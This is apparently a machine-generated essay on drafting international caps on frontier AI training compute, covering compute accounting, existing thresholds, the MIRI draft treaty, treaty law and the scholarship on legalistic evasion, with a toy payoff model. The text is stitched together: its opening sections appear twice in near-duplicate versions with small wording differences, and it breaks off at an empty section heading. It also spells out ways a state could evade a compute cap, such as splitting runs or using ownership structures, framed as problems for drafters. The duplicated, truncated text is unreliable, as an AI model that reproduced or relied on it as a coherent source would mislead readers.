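# Drafting Verifiable International Limits on Frontier AI Training Runs That Resist Legalistic Circumvention

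## What a limit on training runs is and what circumvention means

A limit on training runs is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Governments might adopt one by treaty if they wanted to slow or stop the development of the most powerful models and did not trust one another to hold back voluntarily. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists.

A limit on training runs is hard to write largely because a state can circumvent it, which means keeping to its words while defeating its purpose. Suppose a state promises that no training run on its territory will exceed a certain number of arithmetic operations. It trains a model almost up to that number, saves the result and declares the run over. The next morning it loads the saved model and trains it for as long again, calling this a second run. The finished model has now had nearly twice the permitted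 computation, but the state reports that it has complied, which is true on a literal reading of its promise.

### Training compute

A modern AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The count is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A thousand H100s (the NVIDIA chip that is the usual yardstick), running at 40% of their rated speed, perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A hundred of them take almost ten months to perform the same total and produce broadly the same model. A limit on the number of chips therefore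 limits training only if it also accounts for time.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pre-training once used nearly all of the compute, but reinforcement learning has used a growing share since "reasoning" models arrived in late 2024.

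For pre-training there is a convenient estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four more. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

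An inspector with accurate figures for both inputs can do that calculation by hand, which is a good part of the appeal of regulating compute. But the parties still have to agree on which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for any one token, and counting them all gives a result eighteen times as large as counting only those in use. The formula fits reinforcement learning even less well, because much of the compute goes to generating attempts, some of which never change a parameter. A treaty that refers to FLOP without settling these points, or without rules for adding runs together, leaves each party to settle them for itself.

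### Thresholds already in law

Several legislatures have written training compute into law. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can contest the classification.

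California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning along with the original run. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

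Pistillo and colleagues trace the first working compute threshold to a measure that preceded these laws, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. That threshold was also 10^26, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also describe an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The bill as introduced had a single threshold of 10^26. The final version added a second, of 3 × 10^25, for anyone who fine-tuned a model that the bill already covered. The second threshold dealt with a domestic problem similar to the two-run problem.

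None of these figures is a ceiling, because a company that crosses one takes on duties but can continue training. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using compute this way. They regard it as an imperfect proxy for danger that is good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they want some mechanism for updating the number. A treaty cap would rely on the same proxy much more heavily. A developer just over the European line owes the Commission tests and reports, whereas a state just over a treaty cap would have to stop, so it would have more to gain from finding a way to count itself under the line. The existing figures also bind only companies that do business in a particular jurisdiction, and they create no obligations between governments. China, whose signature would matter as much as any, has no numerical threshold of this kind in force, although a draft AI law that Chinese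 scholars circulated in 2024 would have singled out models partly by their compute.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Outright prohibition has so far only been proposed. In November 2025 Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty is meant to postpone such AI until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place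 outside monitored facilities, and restrict research that would make the limits obsolete. The ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. By their own figures, it is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and that better algorithms will make a run of 10^24 more capable each year. They acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that verification will leak secrets. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but they want a text ready for when it does. The draft is useful even to readers who reject their view of the danger, because most of the ways around a cap of 10^24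 would also work against a cap a thousand times higher.

### Compliance, evasion, violation and withdrawal

Under a treaty that caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, a state that trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and does not train it further has complied. A state that secretly uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a single uninterrupted run has violated the treaty, and if the other states find out, they won't need to argue about its wording. A state that withdraws by giving notice under the exit clause, waits out the notice period and then trains whatever it likes has not broken the treaty, and the others have had time to prepare.

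Evasion is intentional conduct that arguably satisfies the text of a limit but defeats its purpose. For example, a developer might train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, save it, pause, and then train the same parameters with another 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

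## What a limit on training runs is and what circumvention means

A limit on training runs is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Governments might adopt one by treaty if they wanted to slow or stop the development of the most powerful models and did not trust one another to hold back without an agreement. As of December 2026, no such treaty exists.

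Circumvention means keeping to the words of a commitment while defeating its purpose, and the risk of it is much of what makes a limit on training runs hard to write. Suppose a state promises that no training run on its territory will exceed a certain number of arithmetic operations. It trains a model almost up to that number, saves the result and declares the run over. The next day it loads the saved model and trains it for as long again, calling this a second run. The finished model has had nearly twice the permitted computation, but on a literal reading of its promise the state has complied.

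### Training compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. The count is a total, not a rate. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. A thousand H100s (the NVIDIA chip usually used for comparison), running at 40% of their rated speed, perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. A hundred of them take almost ten months. Both runs use the same total and produce broadly the same model, so a limit on the number of chips does not limit training unless it also accounts for time.

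Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to improve the predictions. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pre-training once took nearly all the compute, but reinforcement learning has taken a growing share since "reasoning" models arrived in late 2024.

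For pre-training there is a convenient estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. So C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

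An inspector with two truthful figures can do that calculation by hand, which is much of the appeal of regulating compute. But the inspector has to choose which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses only a fraction of them for any one token, so counting all of them gives an answer eighteen times larger than counting only those in use. The formula fits reinforcement learning even less well, since the model spends much of its compute generating attempts, some of which never change a parameter. A treaty that mentions FLOP without settling these points, or without rules for adding runs together, leaves each party to settle them for itself.

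### Thresholds already in law

Several legislatures have written training compute into law. The European Union's AI Act, which the Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way.

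California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning along with the original run. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

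These laws had predecessors. Pistillo and colleagues identify President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working compute threshold. It was also set at 10^26, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. They also discuss an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. As introduced, the bill had one compute threshold, 10^26. The final version added a second, 3 × 10^25, for anyone who fine-tuned a model that the bill already covered. This second threshold addressed a domestic problem similar to the two-run problem.

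A company that crosses any of these thresholds takes on duties but can continue training. Pistillo and colleagues recommend using thresholds this way. They regard compute as an imperfect proxy for danger that is good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they want a mechanism for updating the number. A treaty cap would rely much more heavily on the same proxy. A developer just over the European threshold must give the Commission tests and reports, whereas a state just over a treaty cap would have to stop, so it would have a stronger incentive to find a way to count itself under the limit. The existing thresholds also bind only companies that do business in a particular jurisdiction, and they do not give any government an obligation to another government to limit training.

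### The MIRI draft agreement

An outright prohibition exists only as a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, is a full draft treaty with commentary. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the development of AI much smarter than people. The treaty aims to postpone such AI until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. It would also forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities,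 and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. The ceiling is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of California's. By the paper's own figures, it is below the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3 (about 4 × 10^24), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). The paper defends so low a ceiling on the ground that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. It acknowledges drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of the American lead and the risk that verification will leak secrets. It also concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and is meant to provide a text for when it does. The draft is useful even to readers who reject its view of the danger, because most of the ways around a cap of 10^24 would also work against a cap a thousand times higher.

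### Compliance, evasion, violation and withdrawal

Under a treaty that caps each training run at 10^24 FLOP, a state that trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and does not train it further has complied. A state that secretly uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a single uninterrupted run has violated the treaty, and if the other states find out, they will not need to argue about its wording. A state that withdraws under the treaty's exit clause, waits out the notice period and then trains models of any size has not broken its commitments, and the other states have had time to prepare.

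Evasion is intentional conduct that arguably satisfies the text of a limit but defeats its purpose. For example, a state might train a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, save it, pause, and then train the same parameters with another 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the better reading of "training run" includes the continuation of an earlier run, the state has violated the limit. Uncertainty about whether the state complied is a large part of what makes the tactic attractive.

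Intention also matters, but it is hard to prove. Engineers often stop training and restart it from saved copies because chips fail or an experiment has gone wrong. An honest restart and an evasive one look much the same physically. A drafter therefore cannot simply forbid restarts, and would be unwise to make the rule depend entirely on what the engineers intended.

### What the law of treaties supplies

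A treaty on training runs would build on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and leave treaties. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but the State Department has long accepted much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

Article 18 covers the time before a treaty enters into force. A state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose (what the treaty is meant to achieve) until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty while it waits for entry into force, provided the wait is not unduly long. With AI, the obvious worry is that a signatory will train the largest model it can before the cap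 takes effect. Article 18 gives the other signatories rather weak grounds for complaint, because the state can argue that the cap would still limit later runs and so its purpose has not been defeated. The state can also end its duty by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 for the statute of the International Criminal Court. Making the cap apply provisionally from the day of signature, which article 25 permits, would give better protection.

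Once the treaty is in force, article 26 requires the parties to perform it in good faith, but this is only a partial answer to the two-run state. In a 1997 case between Hungary and Slovakia, the International Court of Justice held that good faith obliges parties to apply a treaty reasonably and so that its purpose can be realised. But in a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, it had held that good faith does not create an obligation where none would otherwise exist. A court can therefore use good faith to choose between two readings of "training run", but not to limit something the parties never mentioned. The International Court of Justice can also hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, so in practice each party may end up judging its own good faith.

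Article 31 governs the choice between readings. An interpreter must give the terms of a treaty their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter considers all of these together and cannot use purpose to rewrite the text. Context includes the preamble and any annexes. If the parties state in the preamble that they mean to limit the total computation behind any one model, a reading under which every pause resets the count becomes hard to defend. A preamble that records only a shared wish for responsible AI does little to weaken the case of a state that claims to have done two separate runs.

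Two other parts of article 31 bear on circumvention. One gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended it, so a definition of "training run" in the treaty overrides what engineers mean by the phrase. The other requires interpreters to take account of later practice that establishes the parties' agreement about meaning. If one state openly splits its runs for five years and the others know but don't object, their silence may become evidence that the treaty allows splitting. Objecting early would be easier than disputing that interpretation later.

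### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Under the seventh item, the two sides would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents.

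The White House announced the same arrangement as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and its fact sheet reported that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry's English text uses "AI" throughout. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the fact sheet also left "incident" undefined. These problems hardly matter for an exchange of views, but in a treaty with a cap, any party looking for a way out could exploit an undefined trigger word and two official texts that name the regulated technology differently.

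As the visit ended, Trump ruled out a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the CBS News article *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and saw no reason to share it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

The November talks added a little. On 10 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in China around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any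 written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and reported that nobody had given details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

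The US government's arrangements with its own AI companies are also weak. According to the Czech outlet iDNES.cz, in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump signed an accord with AI firms in late September that he described as morally binding. On 3 December officials met six of the signatories to set dates for it. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern external auditors, internal controls and board committees, and none restricts the size of a training run.

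No binding international limit on training compute is in force, and neither the US nor China has announced negotiations on one. Trump and Xi may discuss the guardrails again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump expects Xi to attend, as AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

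## Why states keep to the letter of a treaty and defeat its purpose

If the United States and China did agree on a cap, its drafters would need a view on why governments fail to keep treaties, since the remedy depends on the cause. A government that cannot measure what its companies train needs engineers and monitoring equipment. Deterring secret training requires a risk of detection and punishment. Equipment and inspectors help much less when a government finds that the text arguably permits what it wants to do. Scholars spent much of the 1990s debating how far breaches come from incapacity and how far from calculation, and they paid much less attention to this kind of evasion.

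### Managing compliance or enforcing it

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They do not claim to have proved this, and they think nobody could prove the rival assumption that states comply only when it benefits them. They find their own assumption plausible because governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials follow existing rules rather than recalculate every decision, and states feel some obligation to obey the law.

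On this view few breaches are deliberate. Many come from wording that reasonable people can read differently, and others from a lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. Economies also take years to change, so a state moving towards compliance can appear to be cheating in any given year. Chayes and Chayes, who are lawyers, treat these causes as defences a state might plead. Their remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency. They also describe "jawboning", in which other states ask a state to justify suspect conduct until it runs out of excuses and must either conform or break the rule openly. They accept some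 non-compliance, much as the police seem to accept that drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit.

Much of this would apply to a limit on training. Chayes and Chayes distinguish treaties about what states themselves do, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, from treaties that oblige states to control private activity, such as limits on sulphur emissions. Private companies do most of the large training in the United States, so the American government would have to set up a regulator, find the data centres and teach the companies how to count their training compute. An early overrun could easily happen because a company mistakenly left part of its reinforcement learning out of the total. Without a consultation procedure, the other parties might take the overrun for a hostile act.

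Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agree that states mostly comply with treaties, but deny that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. In their example, a school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals chose easier music. States likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to break. It is more useful to ask how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, which Downs and colleagues call its depth. For instance, most of the emissions cuts that people credit to the Montreal Protocol came before its ratification.

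In one model, two countries would each set tariffs of 100% if they had no agreement. If one cheats on an agreement, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the general result is that a deeper treaty needs a heavier punishment.

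A cap set well above any planned training run would have high compliance but restrain nobody. The MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is at the other extreme, since companies have already trained models beyond it. It would need strong penalties, and the usual one, retaliation in kind, may not work. A country can answer a tariff with a tariff at any time, but the threat to resume training does little to deter a state that has already cheated its way to a long lead. The parties would probably need something else to withhold, such as chips.

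Both camps cite the case of oil tankers. For more than twenty years, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains often exceeded these limits, which nobody could check. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which keep oil out of the discharged water, and compliance rose to nearly 100%. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that authorities could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues add that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, so easy inspection alone would probably not have persuaded owners to install them.

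Treaty disputes are often less clear than the question of whether a tanker had the tanks. Chayes and Chayes describe states that satisfy the letter of an obligation, "leaving others to argue about the spirit". World trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for the Japanese producers to limit their sales "voluntarily", without the United States imposing a quota. Jawboning works badly against a government that can say it obeyed the text, and punishment may never begin because the other parties cannot agree that a violation occurred.

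### Evasion as a category of its own

Buzas (2017), in *Evading international law*, adds to the definition of evasion that the state wants to minimise inconvenient obligations in an arguably legal way. He classifies conduct by whether it follows the letter of the law and whether it follows the purpose. Soviet whalers who ignored quotas, closed seasons and protected species violated both. If a state's ships hunt past the end of the season because a storm has cut off their radios, the state has broken the letter but respected the purpose, and is the well-meaning offender Chayes and Chayes have in mind. An evader follows the letter but violates the purpose. Earlier classifications had no category for evaders, so researchers tended to count them as compliant.

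Buzas calls evasion a false positive because inspections can record it as compliance. If inspectors check only that each declared run stayed under the cap, they will report full compliance by a state that splits its runs to stay below it, and more inspections of the same kind will give the same result.

The definition requires intention, and Buzas suggests two ways to establish it. One is to find officials discussing what they are doing, usually in private. The other is to look for conduct that makes little sense except as a way around a particular rule. For example, when international banking rules made credit guarantees of more than a year costly, banks issued 364-day guarantees and renewed them each time they were about to expire. The same test could help tell honest restarts from evasive ones. If a dozen runs each stopped just below the cap and resumed from the same saved model, it would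 be hard to attribute the pattern to failing chips.

In his account, states evade a treaty's purpose when the alternatives are burdensome, unavailable or ineffective. They also need a wide enough gap between the treaty's letter and its purpose, and lawyers able to find it. Poor drafting and literal interpretation widen the gap. If no court or other third party can rule on the treaty's meaning, the evading state faces little legal risk.

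He separates evasion from the flexibility that negotiators build into a treaty, such as reservations, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal. A state that invokes an escape clause in the circumstances for which the parties wrote it is not evading the treaty. If the clause has precise conditions that others can check, a state that misuses it is breaking the treaty rather than evading it. Evaders abuse exceptions that are too loose, but they also look for unplanned openings when a treaty allows too little flexibility. Under a training cap, an exemption for "safety research" that each government applied to itself would be too loose. A cap with no exemptions might push governments towards inventive readings of "training".

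In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The whaling convention lets each member issue permits for scientific research as it sees fit, and Japan launched a research programme in 1987, right after the moratorium took effect. That programme and its successor killed more than 10,000 whales, and the successor produced two peer-reviewed papers. Other members objected for years with little success. But Japan had accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 2007, which allowed Australia to sue. In 2014 the court interpreted the research exception in light of the convention's purpose and ordered Japan to stop the successor programme. The next year Japan excluded whaling disputes from the court's jurisdiction.

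A European Union directive gives EU citizens a right to live in other member states, but the French public was hostile to Roma immigrants from Romania and Bulgaria. In August 2010 the interior ministry sent local officials a secret memo telling them to give priority to Roma when clearing camps and expelling people. The press obtained the memo, and the European Commission threatened to take France to court. France dropped all mention of Roma and relied on other methods, including an offer of 300 euros per adult and 100 per child to leave "voluntarily", with an implicit threat of expulsion. The Commission suspended its action. Romanians and Bulgarians made up 82% of the 10,600 people repatriated in 2011.

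In the third case, banks got around the Basel Accord of 1988, which required them to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with a $100,000 pool of ordinary loans therefore needed $8,000 of capital. Banks learned to divide such a pool into safer and riskier securities. If a bank concentrated most of the default risk in $5,000 of securities, guaranteed those and sold the rest, it needed only $5,000 of capital, though it still carried most of the risk. The Federal Reserve estimated that the sums involved exceeded $200 billion. Supervisors judged nearly all banks well capitalised because they relied on the same ratios that the banks were manipulating.

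Buzas chose these cases because they fit his theory, so they show that evasion happens in very different settings but not how common it is. The banking case seems the closest to AI because private firms did the evading and regulators used a number as a proxy for danger, as they would with a FLOP count.

### Creative compliance and hyper-legalism

Buzas (2018), *Is the Good News About Law Compliance Good News About Norm Compliance?*, argues that the laws states write to express a social norm never match it perfectly. Governments under pressure from both the norm's supporters and its opponents use the difference to satisfy each side. One example is the Czech practice of placing Roma children in special schools. Helfer (2022), reviewing Buzas's later book *Evading International Norms*, notes that the norm of racial equality in the book includes equal outcomes and extends beyond the treaties,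 though the European Court of Human Rights did find indirect discrimination in the Czech case in 2007.

With AI, the norm might be that nobody should build a system too dangerous to control, while the law might only forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A government could then tell worried citizens that it respects the cap and tell its defence ministry that better algorithms are compensating for the limit on computation. A preamble about total computation would help stop states from splitting a large run into smaller ones, but it would not cover a more capable model trained within the permitted total.

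Lawyers do much of the work of evasion, and McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, describes how, drawing on research into tax and accounting, some of it with Christopher Whelan. Taxpayers may comply willingly, comply grudgingly or break the law, but those with good advisers can also choose what she calls creative compliance. They look for gaps, exemptions and rigid thresholds in the law and rearrange their affairs around them. When British employers paid bonuses in shares to avoid national insurance contributions, the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, and employers switched to paying bonuses in fine wine.

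A more elaborate device was the "orphan subsidiary". British law in the 1980s required a company to include a subsidiary's debts in its group accounts if it owned more than half of the subsidiary's equity or controlled the composition of its board. So a company would take half the shares and appoint half the directors, and its bank would do the same with the other half. But the company's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's, so the company controlled the subsidiary while keeping the subsidiary's debts out of the group accounts. Developers could use similar arrangements to avoid a rule that adds together all the runs of "the same developer" if the rule defined the developer by shareholding alone.

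McBarnet points out that such cases shift the question from whether the law is being enforced to whether it can be. The tax office cannot impose penalties until it defeats the taxpayer's claim to have complied, and it may lose. Broad principles help, though advisers and courts tend to turn them back into detailed rules.

Some people who read a rule in their own favor do so sincerely. Picciotto (2004), in *Constructing Compliance*, objects that talk of complying with the letter and avoiding the spirit assumes that everyone agrees on what the rule requires. People's views of what a rule means depend partly on what they think it ought to mean. The meat importer William Vestey moved his headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to escape British wartime tax on his worldwide business, and later told a royal commission that he wanted only to be taxed equally with his foreign competitors. Similarly, one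 government might sincerely believe that generating practice attempts for a model is not training, while another thinks it obviously is. Accusing the first government of bad faith would not settle the disagreement, but Chayes and Chayes's remedy of consultation might.

Refugee law shows how governments behave when they mean to avoid an obligation. *Hyper-legalism and Obfuscation* (Ghezelbash, 2021) uses "hyper-legalism" for an overly formalistic, bad-faith way of interpreting international duties. Some states, for example, treat asylum seekers who are physically on their territory as legally absent. In 2001 Britain stationed immigration officers at Prague airport to turn back likely asylum seekers, most of them Roma, and argued that people who had never left their country were not refugees. The House of Lords held in 2004 that this did not breach the Refugee Convention, but that the officers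 had unlawfully discriminated on racial grounds. That outcome supports Ghezelbash's recommendation to read a treaty together with other law that covers the same conduct.

Ghezelbash finds that governments turn to secrecy when their conduct is too plainly unlawful for any such argument. They push boats back far out at sea, say nothing about their legal reasons and prosecute officials who talk. Better interpretation is useless against secrecy because nobody knows what to interpret. The remedy is to get independent observers to the scene. A training treaty would need better interpretation to deal with a government that openly defends its split runs, and independent observers to deal with one that will not reveal what its military data centre does.

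### An illustrative model

A small model shows how these remedies interact. Its numbers are invented and only their relative sizes matter. A state can comply, evade or violate. Complying is worth 0. Either of the other choices is worth

g − d × r × P

where g is the gain from the extra training, d is the chance that the other parties discover it, r is the chance that they then agree to respond, and P is what their response would cost the state.

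Suppose that a state gains 10 by violating a treaty but only 6 by evading it, because an evader can train only in ways the text can be read to allow. Either way, the state loses 20 if the other parties respond. If they discover a plain violation, they agree to respond nine times in ten. If they discover an evasion under a loosely worded treaty, they spend months arguing about whether it was lawful and respond only twice in ten. With clearer wording, they respond to a discovered evasion six times in ten. Weak verification has a 0.2 probability of detecting the extra training, and strong verification has a 0.8 probability.

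| Verification and text | Comply | Evade | Violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak verification, loose text | 0 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Strong verification, loose text | 0 | 2.8 | −4.4 |
| Strong verification, clear text | 0 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Weak verification, clear text | 0 | 3.6 | 6.4 |

The state at first violates the treaty. Better detection alone makes it switch to evasion, which is roughly what France did after the leak. Under the loose text, even certain detection would not make it comply, since evasion would still be worth 6 − 1 × 0.2 × 20 = 2. With clearer text and strong verification, the state complies, because evasion is no longer worthwhile once the chance of an agreed response exceeds 37.5%. With clearer text but no verification, it keeps violating the treaty in secret.

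The example also illustrates the point Downs and colleagues make about depth. If the parties lower the cap so far that both gains double, violating is worth 5.6 even with clear text and strong verification, so the state violates again. Doubling the state's loss from the response to 40 restores compliance.

The model leaves a lot out. An evader who is confident of the legal argument may act openly, which raises the chance of discovery. A government rarely knows any of the quantities in the model. The model also assumes that a state cannot leave the treaty.

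### How far the theory applies to a security treaty

Several of the best-documented cases of evasion concern migrants and minorities, who are not parties to the treaties that protect them. Other governments lose little when France pays Roma families to leave. Evading a training cap, however, would endanger the other parties themselves. They could resume training or stop selling chips without a court's permission, so a clever legal argument would protect the evader less. If the stakes are high enough and detection is poor, a state may not bother with legal arguments. Downs and colleagues note that the naval powers between the world wars built ships well over their treaty limits and misreported the sizes.

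There are still reasons to expect evasion. States seldom let a court judge their security commitments, and a state responding to an AI breach would probably need allies, who could use any doubt about the law as a reason to stay out. Rivals can also tolerate suspected violations. Chayes and Chayes point out that American presidents reported alleged Soviet arms-control violations to Congress for years without any serious move to withdraw from the treaties.

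In *When intelligence accountability backfires*, Duroy argues that as liberal democracies faced more exposure of their intelligence activities, they moved from secrecy to public legal justification, and used the justifications to reshape the rules to fit their policies. Even a government that breaks the law may want a legal justification. The University of Essex's *International law in security contexts* (2026), an article about Duroy's research, recalls that Russia invoked self-defence and the prevention of genocide when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, though few international lawyers were persuaded. If exposure has the same effect on AI programmes, better verification will produce more disputes about wording.

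Eliminating evasion may be a mistake, because a state that can bend a treaty under pressure may stay in it, and the other parties may prefer that to its withdrawal. Downs and colleagues suggest that governments deliberately keep trade penalties low enough to let one another defect when domestic political pressure is strong. In the model, suppose withdrawal is worth 1 to the state, because it could train freely but so could its rivals. Under the loose text with strong verification, the state would stay and evade, which is worth 2.8, but under the clear text it would leave.

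Japan's history fits this pattern in part. It stayed in the whaling convention for more than three decades after the moratorium vote and left in 2019, five years after losing in court. Between the ruling and its exit, Japan started a smaller research hunt and failed to win a vote to resume commercial whaling, so the ruling was not the only cause. After leaving, it hunted commercially in its own waters and gave up whaling in the Antarctic.

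The argument for tolerance is weaker for AI. A state that kills too many whales one year can kill fewer the next, but a state that has trained a forbidden model keeps it and can easily copy it. If a training treaty needs some flexibility, an exemption that the other parties approve before the run starts would be safer than a gap that one of them discovers afterwards.

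## Five earlier limits and how their texts were repaired

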